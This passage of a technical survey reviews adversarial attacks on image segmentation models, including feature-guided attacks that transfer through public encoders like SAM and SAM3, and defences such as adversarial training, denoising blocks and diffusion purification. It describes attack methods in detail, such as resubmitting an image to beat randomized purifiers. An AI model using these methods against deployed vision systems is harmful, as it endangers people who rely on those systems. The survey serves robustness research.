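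Such surrogates are not hard to get. Halmosi and colleagues used trained networks that the developers of PGD-AT, DDC-AT and PIR-AT had shared. An attacker who suspects that a product uses adversarial training could start from one of these and wouldn't need to know which recipe the target used, since the PGD-AT surrogate worked about equally well against DDC-AT and SegPGD-AT.

### Training on FSPGD's perturbations

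Adversarial training can use examples from any attack, so an obvious defence against feature-guided perturbations is to train on them. Park and colleagues trained networks on examples from several attacks and tested each network against transferred perturbations.

| Training examples | mIoU under transferred PGD | mIoU under transferred FSPGD |
|---|---|---|
| Output-guided | about 38 to 42 | about 22 to 28 |
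| FSPGD | about 55 | about 53 |

Networks trained on output-guided examples did at least 10 points worse under FSPGD than under PGD. For the network trained on FSPGD, the gap was only about 2 points. This is the best evidence so far that feature-guided training teaches a segmentation network something that output-guided training doesn't.

The FSPGD-trained network beat the PGD-trained one by about 15 points under transferred PGD, although a network trained on PGD would normally be expected to do well against it. This lead is harder to interpret because Park and colleagues give no clean scores for the experiment. The FSPGD-trained network may have been more accurate to begin with. If, for example, its clean score was 58 and the PGD-trained network's was 43, transferred PGD would have lowered each score by about 3 points, and the lead would be little evidence of greater robustness to that attack.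 The narrow gap between the two attacks would still need explaining.

The scores also differ from those in the experiment on existing defences. Under transferred PGD, the PGD-trained PSPNet scored 39.68, while the PSPNet with standard adversarial training scored 69.25 in that experiment. Park and colleagues don't explain the difference. The networks may have trained on different shares of perturbed images, a factor that greatly affected clean scores in Halmosi and colleagues' tests. Different surrogates or training lengths could also be responsible.

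There are no white-box tests of the FSPGD-trained network either. In earlier work, the PSPNet that Halmosi and Jelasity trained on CIRA+ was more accurate on clean images than one trained only on PGD examples, but slightly less robust to direct attacks. FSPGD training could have the same effect, and the higher clean accuracy could then raise scores under a transferred attack.

An adaptive attacker would also avoid the exact perturbations used in training. FSPGD computes its loss at one layer, by default the second block of the third stage in a ResNet-50. In Park and colleagues' tests on undefended networks, the other blocks of that stage worked nearly as well. With a ResNet-50 PSPNet as surrogate and a ResNet-101 DeepLabv3 as target, the target's mIoU on VOC fell to between 16.8 and 20.5 for all five blocks they tried. A defender who trains at one layer therefore can't assume an attacker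 will use the same one. An attacker could also switch to a different objective, such as GenSeg's. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated GenSeg on a wide range of undefended networks, but how well its generator works against adversarially trained ones is an open question.

One practical advantage of training on FSPGD is that the attack needs only the features at the chosen layer, so an implementation can skip the rest of the encoder and the whole decoder while it computes the perturbation. However, the internal loss adds computation because it compares every location with every other, which means about a million comparisons for a 32 by 32 feature map. Whether the attack takes less computation overall depends on the size of the feature map and the network.

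### Does RP-PGD training help?

RP-PGD-AT adds nothing to the network, so the trained model runs no slower. Under 100 iterations of direct PGD, Zhang and colleagues' PSPNet scored 18.69 on VOC after three-step RP-PGD-AT and 23.14 after seven-step RP-PGD-AT, about 5 and 6 points more than with PGD-AT. On Cityscapes, it scored 18.57 after three-step RP-PGD-AT, almost 15 points more than with PGD-AT.

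Zhang and colleagues say they ran each experiment seven times and averaged the results. But for PSPNet under 100-iteration PGD, all eight of their scores for the baselines, PGD-AT and SegPGD-AT, match to the second decimal the ones Gu and colleagues had published earlier. New training runs would almost certainly have given slightly different numbers, so these were probably copied from the earlier paper. Part of RP-PGD-AT's lead could then come from differences between the two groups' training code.

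Song and colleagues later retrained models with both recipes for their comparison with EroSeg-AT and found a much smaller benefit. The table shows each group's reported gain, in points of mIoU, for three-step RP-PGD-AT over three-step PGD-AT under 20 iterations of direct PGD.

| Network and dataset | Zhang and colleagues | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, VOC | 7.5 | 2.2 |
| PSPNet, Cityscapes | 12.3 | 1.8 |
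| DeepLabv3, VOC | 4.7 | 0.0 |
| DeepLabv3, Cityscapes | 10.7 | 0.3 |

The average gain is 8.8 points in the original paper and 1.1 in the retest. With seven training steps, the gains are 7.5 and 1.5. Song and colleagues were promoting a competing method, and their test attacks may have used a smaller step size, so their figures aren't necessarily the right ones. But RP-PGD-AT's advantage clearly depends on the set-up.

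There is little sign that the prototype loss protects specifically against feature-guided perturbations. In the VOC tests with an adversarially trained surrogate, RP-PGD-AT beat the other recipes by about 6 points under RP-PGD and by 4 to 6 points under SegPGD, which uses only the output. If the network had mainly learned to keep its class prototypes apart, one would expect a clearer advantage under RP-PGD, which tries to merge them. Training the same network with and without the prototype loss would show whether the loss gives this specific protection.

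None of these transfer tests includes a PIR-AT network, although PIR-AT models have been the most robust under direct attack. On VOC at 8/255, the ConvNeXt-T version kept 34.6 mIoU when attackers had full access to its weights. A feature-guided perturbation from a surrogate would probably do less damage, because the attacker lacks that access, but the direct attacks in that evaluation all used output losses. The most useful missing experiment would generate FSPGD perturbations on one PIR-AT network and test them on another with a different encoder.

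## Architectures and encoders designed for stable features

Adversarial training usually changes how a network learns its weights and leaves its design alone. Other defences try to build stability into the design. Some limit how far a small change to the image can move the features. Others limit how much a displaced feature can affect the rest of the image through context modules, the layers that combine information from distant locations.

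For an encoder $E$, the first aim means keeping this ratio small for every image $x'$ in the ε-ball around $x$:

$$\frac{\|E(x')-E(x)\|}{\|E(x)\|}$$

A small ratio isn't enough by itself. An encoder that gave every image the same features would have a ratio of 0 but be useless, and a decoder can still mislabel a pixel whose two highest logits are close together.

Ordinary networks have nothing that keeps a small change in pixels from causing a large change in features. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* that the perturbation budget limits changes to pixels but not to features, and that the change in features grows from layer to layer. In the middle of a ResNet-50, they found feature maps that responded mainly to the object in a clean image but to large parts of the background in the perturbed version.

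Context modules can reduce robustness. Arnab and colleagues tested Dilated-Net with and without its context module. The module improved accuracy on clean images, but the network was slightly more robust without it at every perturbation budget on Cityscapes and at most budgets on VOC.

### Processing the image at several scales

The most robust network in Arnab and colleagues' comparison was a multi-scale version of DeepLab v2. It segments the image at 50%, 75% and 100% of its size with the same weights, enlarges the three outputs to a common size, and keeps the most confident prediction at each pixel. PSPNet was more accurate on clean images but scored lower under attack at every perturbation budget.

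Arnab and colleagues suspected that a perturbation computed at one image size loses its effect at another, because a network's features change considerably when the image is resized. They tested this on VOC using a ten-step attack that pushes each pixel's prediction towards its least likely class, with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale. The table shows each network's mIoU under attack as a percentage of its clean mIoU.

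| Network | Attack at 50% | Attack at 75% | Attack at 100% | Attack at all three scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% only | 18.0 | 92.0 | 96.9 | 20.0 |
| 75% only | 99.5 | 17.9 | 89.9 | 20.4 |
| 100% only | 100.0 | 79.0 | 15.5 | 16.8 |
| All three scales | 99.6 | 90.2 | 91.9 | 21.5 |

The multi-scale network keeps 92% of its score under a perturbation computed at full size. Most of this protection is lost when the attacker computes the gradient through all three scales. The network then keeps 21.5%, only 6 points more than the full-size network keeps under direct attack.

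An FCN trained at a single scale also became more robust when Arnab and colleagues gave it multi-scale inputs, so the gain comes from the resizing rather than from anything the network learned.

The multi-scale network also makes a better surrogate. Its perturbations left a ResNet-based FCN with 74.1% of its score, compared with 80.3% for perturbations from the full-size version. Gu and colleagues later used random rescaling to make their attack transfer better, so processing at several scales, which had looked like a defence, also helps attackers. All of Arnab and colleagues' attacks were output-guided, but an attacker could also compute a feature loss at several scales.

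### Denoising the features

Xie and colleagues tried to remove the displacement inside the network. They added denoising blocks to image classifiers, and their best version replaces the feature vector $x_i$ at each location with a weighted average over all locations:

$$y_i = \frac{1}{C(x)}\sum_j f(x_i,x_j)\,x_j$$

The weight $f(x_i,x_j)$ depends on how similar the two vectors are, and $C(x)$ normalises the result. Because averaging can also erase useful detail, the block passes the average through a small learned layer and adds the output to the original features, which lets the network learn how much denoising to apply.

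Xie and colleagues put four of these blocks into a ResNet-152 and trained it on ImageNet using only perturbed images, with 30 PGD steps and a perturbation budget of 16 on the 0–255 scale. The blocks raised accuracy from 52.5% to 55.7% under 10 iterations of PGD, and from 39.2% to 42.6% under 2,000. The attacker computed gradients through the blocks, so the gain didn't depend on hiding them from the attacker. Accuracy on clean images also rose, from 62.3% to 65.3%.

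Extra capacity doesn't explain the improvement, since adding four ordinary blocks helped less, as did adding four blocks with the learned layer but no averaging. But the denoising blocks added only about 3 points to what adversarial training achieved alone. Xie and colleagues report no scores under attack for denoising networks trained on clean images, so their results don't support replacing adversarial training with the blocks.

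The white-box attacks targeted a randomly chosen wrong class. Causing any misclassification is easier, so the absolute scores probably overstate the networks' robustness. Xie and colleagues found it hard to compare feature noise between networks, so their evidence that the blocks clean the features consists of example images.

Feature-guided attacks could be a particular problem for this kind of averaging. In the toy example with two cars, suppose a block averages only the cars' features. If both have turned towards the road, their average has too, and the block removes almost none of the perturbation. If they have turned in opposite directions, an equal average would bring car A's features back to within about 8 degrees of their clean direction. But because the two vectors are no longer similar, softmax weights based on their dot products would give car B only 18% of the weight, and car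 A would still be about 42 degrees off, compared with 53 before averaging.

FSPGD's internal loss reduces the similarity that the denoising block uses to choose what to average. Real blocks use learned measures of similarity and might resist the attack better, but Park and colleagues did not test FSPGD on a denoising network.

### Context as a defence

*Non-Local Context Encoder* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2019) applies a similar block to medical image segmentation. The module averages features across the whole image, compares them with a learned set of typical features, and uses the result to strengthen or weaken each feature channel. The network has one module at each of four levels of a ResNet encoder.

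He and colleagues chose to change the network's design rather than use adversarial training, which they considered too dependent on the attacks used to generate the examples. They argue that information from related locations dilutes the noise at any one pixel. They also argue that anatomy makes an attack harder, because the left lung provides evidence about the right one and an attacker would have to perturb both. They report that their network outperformed other medical segmentation methods under attack on chest X-rays and images of skin lesions.

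These arguments conflict with the Dilated-Net result, and with Nakka and Salzmann's finding that networks which rely more on context are easier to attack from a distance. If a model uses the left lung to correct its segmentation of the right, a perturbation on the left can also affect the right. Context may be more useful in chest X-rays, where the layout hardly varies, than in street scenes. But He and colleagues illustrate the problem with iterative FGSM, a relative of PGD that is guided by the model's output and is not designed to displace the features that the module averages. A test with a loss on those features would better show whether the module keeps them stable.

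*Denoised Non-Local Neural Network for Semantic Segmentation* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that removes "attention noise", meaning inconsistencies in how strongly the network links pixels of the same class or of different classes. Despite the name, this denoising is meant to improve accuracy on ordinary images, which is not evidence of robustness to attack. One part of the network uses predicted classes to decide which pixels belong together, so an attack that changes those predictions could also corrupt the links.

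### Several tasks on one encoder

A multi-task network has one encoder and several decoders, for example one for segmentation and one for estimating the distance to each point in the scene. Researchers hope that features that must serve several tasks will depend less on quirks an attacker can exploit.

*Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* (2020) tested multitask learning combined with adversarial training on Cityscapes. The single-task network trained on attacks against segmentation, and the multi-task networks trained on attacks against all their tasks. Under the Houdini attack, with a perturbation budget of 4 on the 0–255 scale, the single-task network scored 17.05 mIoU and three multi-task versions scored between 17.36 and 19.45. On clean images, the multi-task versions scored 43.3 to 43.7, compared with 41.95 for the single-task network.

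The best gain is 2.4 points, and the worst is close to nothing, so the choice of extra task matters. These results also say little about feature-guided perturbations. An attack on the encoder's features needs neither decoder, and if it succeeds, it can damage every task at once. (Some detectors compare the outputs of different tasks to look for such damage.)

### Attacks through a public encoder

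Sharing an encoder between products creates the same risk on a larger scale. The Segment Anything Model (SAM) outlines whatever object a user indicates with a point or a box, without naming its class. Its weights are public, and developers often adapt its transformer encoder to a new task and train a new decoder. An attacker can then use the public model as a surrogate closely related to the target, even without knowing the task or the training data.

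*Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack for this situation, called UMI-GRAT. The attack starts with a universal perturbation computed in advance from 20,000 natural images. The attacker adjusts this perturbation to the target image, then runs ten iterations that push the public encoder's features away from their clean values.

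Fine-tuning changes the encoder, so the direction that works best on the public version may not be best on the target. UMI-GRAT allows for this by adding random variation to the loss. If $\Delta_i$ is the difference between the perturbed and clean features after module $i$ of $m$, the attack maximises

$$\left\|\Delta_m + \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=1}^{m-1} r_i\,\Delta_i\right\|$$

where the $r_i$ are random noise. A perturbation that keeps this loss high under many random draws should depend less on the exact weights.

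With a budget of 10 on the 0–255 scale, UMI-GRAT lowered the Dice coefficient, another measure of overlap, from 81.88 to 5.22 on a SAM-based model that segments organs in CT scans. A plain momentum attack on the same encoder lowered it only to 40.83. Adding just the noisy loss to the momentum attack lowered it to 6.34, while adding just the universal starting point lowered it to 37.54, so the loss accounts for most of the improvement.

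Xia and colleagues also measured how far the features moved in the target model, which most transfer studies don't do. On the medical and shadow-detection models, the momentum attack moved the public encoder's features a long way but the fine-tuned encoder's much less. UMI-GRAT moved the fine-tuned encoder's features almost as far as the public encoder's. This is direct evidence that an attack can move features in an unseen model, though the target here is a modified copy of the surrogate's encoder, not an independent network.

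*SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces VeSCA, an attack that looks for a set of perturbed images, rather than a single one, whose weighted averages also displace the features. It then picks one of those averages at random. This makes the attack less likely to depend on one narrow weakness of the public encoder. VeSCA also moves its starting point towards the average features of 40 images from SAM's training data.

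The table shows results from Qin and colleagues' tests at the same budget. Attack-SAM targets the output masks, and the other attacks target the encoder's features. Higher is better for recall and precision, and lower is better for error.

| Task | Clean | Attack-SAM | Momentum attack | UMI-GRAT | VeSCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow detection, error rate | 1.0 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 12.0 | 13.2 |
| Road mapping, recall | 67.9 | 47.1 | 34.1 | 23.0 | 20.0 |
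| Segmentation from text, average precision | 51.3 | 46.4 | 42.1 | 32.8 | 28.9 |

The feature-guided attacks did far more damage than Attack-SAM. VeSCA beat UMI-GRAT by only 2.9 points of recall, which Qin and colleagues emphasise as a 12.7% improvement. The tests included original, lightly adapted and fully fine-tuned encoders, so retraining all the weights doesn't necessarily remove the inherited weakness.

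Output-guided attacks can transfer within this family too. In *Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models*, Shen, Li and Wang (2024) tried to hide an object no matter where on it the user clicks. They attacked the output masks for a grid of points and randomly altered the image's frequencies at each step. They report that perturbations made on the smallest SAM model also worked on several variants and on an online service.

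### One perturbation for SAM3

SAM3, released in 2025, accepts a noun phrase such as "yellow bus" and segments every matching object. It estimates the probability that the concept is present in the image, then multiplies every candidate mask's score by that probability. If an attack makes the concept seem absent, even accurate masks score too low to be kept.

Wang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation*, computed a single perturbation that works across images and phrases. Their attack, UCD, lowers the final scores, shrinks and displaces the masks, and shifts the image features, which are the same for every phrase. With the perturbation limited to 8/255, it lowered SAM3's average precision over five datasets from 59.43 to 18.73. The same perturbation, computed without access to SAM3.1, lowered that model's score from 45.75 to 13.66.

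The feature loss seems to account for most of UCD's effect. Removing it weakened the attack more than removing any other part, and a version of Xia and colleagues' feature-guided attack adapted to SAM3 scored 21.76, close to UCD's result. When Wang and colleagues perturbed only the first 14 frames of a video clip, precision on the clean fifteenth frame still fell by 10 points, because SAM3 carries information forward from earlier frames.

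Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*, mainly targeted SAM3's confidence that an object is present, using point, box and text prompts together. With a slightly larger budget of 10/255, their perturbation reduced mIoU on still images from 87.5 to 0.07 under text prompts. A white-box attack on SAM3 can therefore be highly effective without a feature loss. Zhou and colleagues also report that the attack transfers between models in the family.

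The two papers disagree about how well older attacks work. In Wang and colleagues' tests, an adapted version of Shen and colleagues' attack lowered SAM3's precision by only about 1 point. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, it cut mIoU under text prompts from 87.5 to 21.6. Wang and colleagues trained each perturbation on 100 images for one pass, while Zhou and colleagues used 1,500 frames and 15 passes. The shorter training probably made the competing attacks look weaker, and UCD might also do more damage with longer training.

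### Adapting SAM to resist attacks

*Robust SAM* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes both a feature-guided attack and a defence. (An unrelated 2024 model, also called RobustSAM, is for degraded images.) To find the encoder channels that matter most, the attack sets one channel at a time to zero and measures how much the output mask changes, first with a point prompt and then with a box. It takes the five most influential channels for each prompt type, keeps those on both lists, and perturbs the image to push them towards the negative of their clean values.

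This selection of key features belongs to the attack, and the defence doesn't use it. The defence instead adjusts the convolutional layers at the end of SAM's encoder, which have about 600,000 weights. It writes each layer's weight matrix as a sum:

$$W = \sum_k p_k\,u_k v_k^{T}$$

Each term links an input pattern to an output pattern, and the singular value $p_k$ sets the strength of the link. Long and colleagues keep the patterns fixed and train only the 512 singular values. If a perturbation relies on links that clean images rarely use, training can weaken those links with little effect on clean images. The method is much less able to separate clean from perturbed images when both use the same links.

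The training data are perturbed VOC images paired with their correct masks. The table gives mIoU for the original and adapted models under the cross-prompt attack at 16/255.

| Test | VOC | COCO | SA-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked, original SAM | 6.4 | 5.9 | 8.1 |
| Attacked, Robust SAM | 35.0 | 29.6 | 36.0 |
| Clean with box, original SAM | 87.1 | 78.8 | 94.0 |
| Clean with box, Robust SAM | 80.9 | 64.2 | 74.0 |
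| Clean with point, original SAM | 53.5 | 38.1 | 32.0 |
| Clean with point, Robust SAM | 71.3 | 54.8 | 28.7 |

Robust SAM helps on datasets it wasn't trained on, but it loses 20 points on clean images from SA-1B, SAM's own training dataset. Training fewer parameters worked better than training more. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, trained about 144,000 parameters and scored 27.0 under attack on VOC and only 63.4 on clean images with a box prompt.

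Some of the adapted model's gain under attack may come from handling ambiguous prompts better rather than from robustness. On clean VOC images with point prompts, it scores almost 18 points higher than the original. A point on a person's shirt could refer to the shirt or the person, and training on VOC probably teaches the model to choose the whole object, which would also raise its scores on perturbed images.

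A larger problem is that Long and colleagues report no adaptive attack. They describe training and testing on sets of adversarial examples, but no step that recomputes the perturbations against the adapted encoder. An attacker with the new weights could repeat the channel selection and optimise against the 512 adjusted values. The 35.0 on VOC is therefore direct evidence of robustness to one feature-guided attack, but only an upper limit on robustness to an attacker who knows the defence.

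Wang and colleagues froze SAM3's image encoder and fine-tuned the layers that turn its features into scores and masks. This raised precision under the original UCD perturbation only from 18.73 to 20.84. Precision was higher, at 32.28, under a new perturbation computed against the fine-tuned model, but the lower score is the relevant one because an attacker can always reuse the old perturbation. Retraining the later layers seems to recover very little once a perturbation has shifted the shared features.

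Wang and colleagues' other defences reduced the drop in precision under attack mainly by lowering precision on clean inputs. Querying SAM3 with four versions of each phrase and combining the answers cut clean precision from 59.43 to 16.55. In the video experiment where the attack perturbed only the first frame, discarding objects whose masks changed too much between frames cut clean precision from 47.45 to 31.44. It also cut precision under attack from 43.45 to 28.90, so the unfiltered model did better in both cases.

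The evidence for adversarially trained encoders, like the ImageNet classifiers that PIR-AT starts from, is stronger, at least against output-guided attacks. Sharing one of these encoders would give every product built on it a better starting point. Attackers would also have a public copy to work on, so the encoder's developers would need to test it with attacks on its features before others build on it.

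## Cleaning the input before segmentation

Purification tries to remove the perturbation from the image before it reaches the segmentation network. A developer can put the same purifier in front of any network without retraining the network, and the purifier's design doesn't depend on whether the attacker used an output loss or a feature loss. However, most purifiers come from image classification, where moving an outline by a few pixels matters little. A purifier for segmentation has to preserve outlines and small objects.

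### Autoencoders and frequency filters

In *DAPAS*, Cho, Jun and colleagues (2019) trained a denoising autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. They trained it on clean images and images with random noise, but never on adversarial perturbations. The version that did best under attack was trained with noise values clustered around ±6/255, to imitate attacks that add or subtract a fixed amount at every pixel.

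Placed in front of a DeepLabv3+ model on VOC, the autoencoder lowered the score on clean images only from 78.4 to 76.3 mIoU. With an attack budget of about 8/255, it raised the score under the single-step attack FGSM from 38.0 to 43.4, and under an iterative version from 10.3 to 53.9. The more damaging iterative attack was easier to clean up, perhaps because its changes to the image were smaller. It apparently took about ten steps of 0.25 on the 0–255 scale, so it could change a colour value by only about 2.5, less than a third of the budget.

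A bigger problem is that Cho and colleagues computed both attacks on DeepLabv3+ alone. The autoencoder is differentiable, so an attacker who knows about it can run PGD through both networks at once.

Kapoor, Bär and colleagues (2020), in *From a Fourier-Domain Perspective on Adversarial Examples to a Wiener Filter Defense*, treated perturbations as sums of waves, from broad gradients to pixel-level texture. Perturbations computed on ICNet, a fast segmentation network, had a grid-shaped pattern in their frequency spectrum, while those computed on an FCN had a box-shaped one. The pattern hardly changed with the image, attack type or attack strength, but it did change when they replaced ICNet's interpolation method, so it seems to come from the network's layers.

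A Wiener filter uses such a pattern to decide how much of each frequency to keep:

$$G = \frac{|X|^2}{|X|^2+|R|^2}$$

$X$ is the clean image's component at that frequency, and $R$ is the perturbation's. The filter keeps 90% of the component if the image has nine times the perturbation's power, and half if their powers are equal. A defender doesn't know the perturbation in a new image, so Kapoor and colleagues averaged $G$ over training images and six attacks.

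On Cityscapes, the filter raised mIoU under attack by about 6 points on ICNet and 3 on the FCN, and lowered mIoU on clean images by 0.5 points. A filter built from a single attack did slightly better across all six attacks, which supports the idea of a shared pattern. One of the six is feature-guided, because it drives up the activations of convolutional layers, but these gains are averages over all the attacks.

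Because the filter depends on the network, it could be weak against transfer attacks. A filter for ICNet suppresses ICNet's grid, but a perturbation from an FCN surrogate would probably have the box-shaped pattern.

Kapoor and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the filter, using backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). This method runs the cleaning step but treats it as leaving the image unchanged when computing the gradient. The Wiener filter did better than JPEG compression, blurring and the other single methods in the comparison. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that BPDA is fairly effective against simple filters, because they barely change a clean image. But an attacker doesn't need an approximation for the Wiener filter, because it only multiplies each frequency by a fixed number. Its exact gradient is easy to compute,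 and an attacker can use it to move the perturbation into frequencies that the filter lets through.

### Adding noise in order to remove it

A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to turn random noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one as a purifier and called the method DiffPure. It first mixes the perturbed image $x_a$ with Gaussian noise $z$:

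$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,z$$

$a_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the step $t$ increases, so later steps have more noise and less of the image. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, from $t$ back to 0, and the network processes the result.

The added noise is meant to mask the perturbation. Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and perturbed images never move further apart as $t$ grows. However, the noise also obscures the image content. Their upper bound on the distance between the purified image and the clean one increases with $t$, and they conclude that $t$ must be large enough to remove the perturbation but small enough to preserve the content.

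A later study of segmentation used two settings, steps 10 and 396 out of 1,000, from which we can estimate how much image content could be lost. With the usual noise schedule, the noise at step 10 has a standard deviation of about 6 on the 0–255 scale, relative to the image. At step 396 it is about 250, nearly the whole range from black to white.

Suppose a distant pedestrian differs from the road by 50 in every colour value. At step 10, this difference is eight times the noise in a single value. At step 396, the pedestrian stands out from the noise by three standard deviations only when about 225 values are averaged, or 75 pixels with three colour values each. A smaller pedestrian leaves little evidence in the noisy image, so the diffusion model fills in whatever is likely there, usually more road. The model can also misplace the outlines of objects, because the noise obscures exactly where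 they end.

Purified images are further from the originals than the perturbed images were. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) measured this on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel images in ten classes. Purification increased the average distance to the clean image from 1.08 to 3.64 and lowered structural similarity (SSIM), a measure of how alike two images look, from 0.965 to 0.796. A classifier can still recognise a frog whose outline has changed, but a segmentation network that correctly labels the new outline will mislabel pixels in the original image.

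To keep more detail, *Divide and Conquer* (Pei, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) adds strong noise only where a classifier focuses and weak noise elsewhere. This is hard to adapt to segmentation, which needs a correct label at every pixel. *DBLP* (Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah, 2025) guides the diffusion model with edge maps for the same purpose.

*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) shows the risk of preserving detail from an image that may be perturbed. Lee and Kim tested GDMP, a purifier that steers the diffusion model towards the input image. On CIFAR-10, steering it towards high structural similarity raised clean accuracy from 87.7% to 93.8%, but lowered accuracy under a strong attack from 38.4% to 6.9%. The guidance had evidently brought back the perturbation along with the detail. The problem was barely visible in a weaker test with BPDA, where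 accuracy fell only from 75.2% to 74.0%.

### Diffusion purification in front of a segmentation network

Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025) measured the trade-off for segmentation in *Beyond Classification*. They trained a segmentation head on the small ViT-S version of DINOv2, a general-purpose transformer encoder. They cleaned the images with a diffusion model trained on ImageNet that removes all the noise in a single pass. Low-noise cleaning used diffusion step 10, and high-noise cleaning used step 396.

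The table shows mIoU on VOC at ε = 3/255, with 50 iterations per attack. MI-FGSM uses momentum, like NI-FGSM. SIA computes its gradients on randomly shifted, flipped or otherwise altered copies of the image so that the perturbation transfers better. In the last two columns, the attacker applies the same kind of cleaning in every iteration.

| Attack | No cleaning | Low noise | High noise | Low noise, attacker expects it | High noise, attacker expects it |
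|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3 | 79.0 | 61.3 | – | – |
| PGD | 10.5 | 54.6 | 61.5 | 12.4 | 52.4 |
| MI-FGSM | 13.5 | 34.6 | 61.3 | 21.9 | 53.6 |
| SIA | 21.3 | 26.0 | 61.5 | 28.5 | 53.3 |

Low-noise cleaning barely reduces performance on clean images and recovers most of the damage from plain PGD. (Some detectors also treat a large change in the output after such cleaning as a sign of an attack.) But the benefit nearly disappears when PGD takes the cleaning into account. SIA left the network at 26.0 without using any information about the purifier, probably because its perturbations have to survive random changes to the image. Feature-guided attacks are also meant to transfer, so low-noise cleaning may do little against them, but Belousov and colleagues did not test this for segmentation.

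High-noise cleaning is much more robust, but it lowers the score on every clean image by 18 points. In one example, the boat disappears from the picture and the label map comes out empty. For a developer who cares only about the average score and expects PGD attacks that anticipate the cleaning, high-noise cleaning is worth using only if attackers perturb more than about 30% of the images.

The score of 52.4 probably also overstates the defence's robustness. The attack used one random noise draw per iteration, and with noise this strong, the gradient depends heavily on the draw. Strong evaluations of image classifiers average the gradient over about 20 draws. When Belousov and colleagues applied the same perturbations to the network without any cleaning, it still scored 76.9, so the attack had found perturbations that did little harm.

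The study also tests a feature-guided attack, but on image retrieval, where the system looks for other photographs of the same building. The attack used PGD, with the cosine similarity between the encoder's summary vectors for the clean and perturbed images as its loss, and reduced mean average precision from 84.5 to 0.5. Low-noise cleaning brought the score back to 81.7, but it fell to 0.5 again when the attacker anticipated the cleaning. With high-noise cleaning, the score was 64.6 against the original attack and 54.6 when the attacker anticipated the cleaning.

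The pattern matches that for segmentation with an output loss, so a feature loss doesn't seem to change much about how purification fails. FSPGD might behave differently, since it displaces a whole grid of vectors in the middle of the encoder rather than one summary vector at the end.

### Better gradients, lower scores

Purifiers have been tested for longer in classification, where their scores have fallen with almost every new evaluation. To get the exact gradient, an attacker has to compute it through every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory, and the purifier's random noise changes the gradient each time. Early evaluations therefore used approximations, which made the attacks weaker.

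Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which reconstructs the gradient by solving a second equation and needs little memory. The method is exact in theory but depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver. Lee and Kim instead computed the gradient through a shortened purifier with fewer denoising steps. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) computed the exact gradient by storing only the intermediate images and recalculating everything else when needed. This takes about twice as long, but memory use no longer grows with the number of steps.

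The table shows DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for each method of computing the gradient. The studies used different samples of test images, so small differences in accuracy mean little.

| How the attacker gets the gradient | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| BPDA, which ignores the purifier in the gradient | 86.1% |
| Adjoint method | 70.6% |
| Shortened purifier | 46.8% |
| Exact gradient | 42.8% |
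| Attacker also knows the purifier's random noise | 16.8% |

*ADBM* (2024) also used full gradients and measured 45.8%, so the estimates from strong attacks agree fairly well. On ImageNet at 4/255, Du and colleagues measured 22% for a ResNet-50 behind DiffPure, compared with 40.9% in the original paper. BPDA, which works against simple filters, overstates DiffPure's accuracy by more than 40 points. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, this is because diffusion purifiers substantially change even clean images, so treating them as if they did nothing gives a misleading gradient.

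The last row of the table comes from *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024), as reported by Liu and Wei. Real attackers can't know the noise in advance, so 16.8% is not a fair estimate of practical robustness. But it suggests that much of DiffPure's apparent strength comes from randomness that hides from the attacker which way to perturb the image, a form of gradient masking. Purification was still useful when Liu and Wei kept the noise fixed, shrinking the spread between slightly different versions of an image from 1.0 to 0.24.

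Randomness gives weak protection if the attacker can try again. Suppose a perturbed image gets past the purifier in 20% of noise draws. After ten uploads of the same file, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89%. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) argues that gradient-based attacks can also steer the diffusion model itself, so that the purifier produces an adversarial image. It concludes that diffusion purification collapses once an evaluation accounts for randomness and repeated submissions.

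*TARO* (2026) tested a DiffPure variant against a low-frequency attack and measured 0.0% accuracy. The attack makes smooth changes that are hard for a denoiser to separate from the image, and it isn't confined to an ε-ball. TARO's own purifier kept substantially more accuracy.

Stopping an attack too early can make a purifier look more robust than it is, even if the attack uses exact gradients. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested purifiers on full-resolution web pages against an attacker who knows the defence. Continuing the attack to 180 iterations lowered one purifier's accuracy by 2.5 points and another's by 15, although with only 20 pages the second figure could be anywhere from 2.5 to 30.

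The problems behind the CIFAR-10 percentages also apply to segmentation, though the percentages themselves don't. A Cityscapes image has 2,048 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image, so evaluators have even more reason to approximate the gradient. Speed is also a bigger obstacle. Huang and colleagues report about 0.2 seconds per image for their accelerated purifier, or about five images a second, while ICNet alone can process 30.

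The diffusion model also has to be trained on images similar to the ones it will clean. When Du and colleagues tried to protect a CIFAR-10 classifier, its accuracy under attack was 35.5% with a purifier trained on CIFAR-10 and 7.7% with one trained on a dataset called FOOD. Belousov and colleagues avoided most of this problem because ImageNet and VOC both contain everyday photographs. Medical scans would probably need a diffusion model trained on similar scans.

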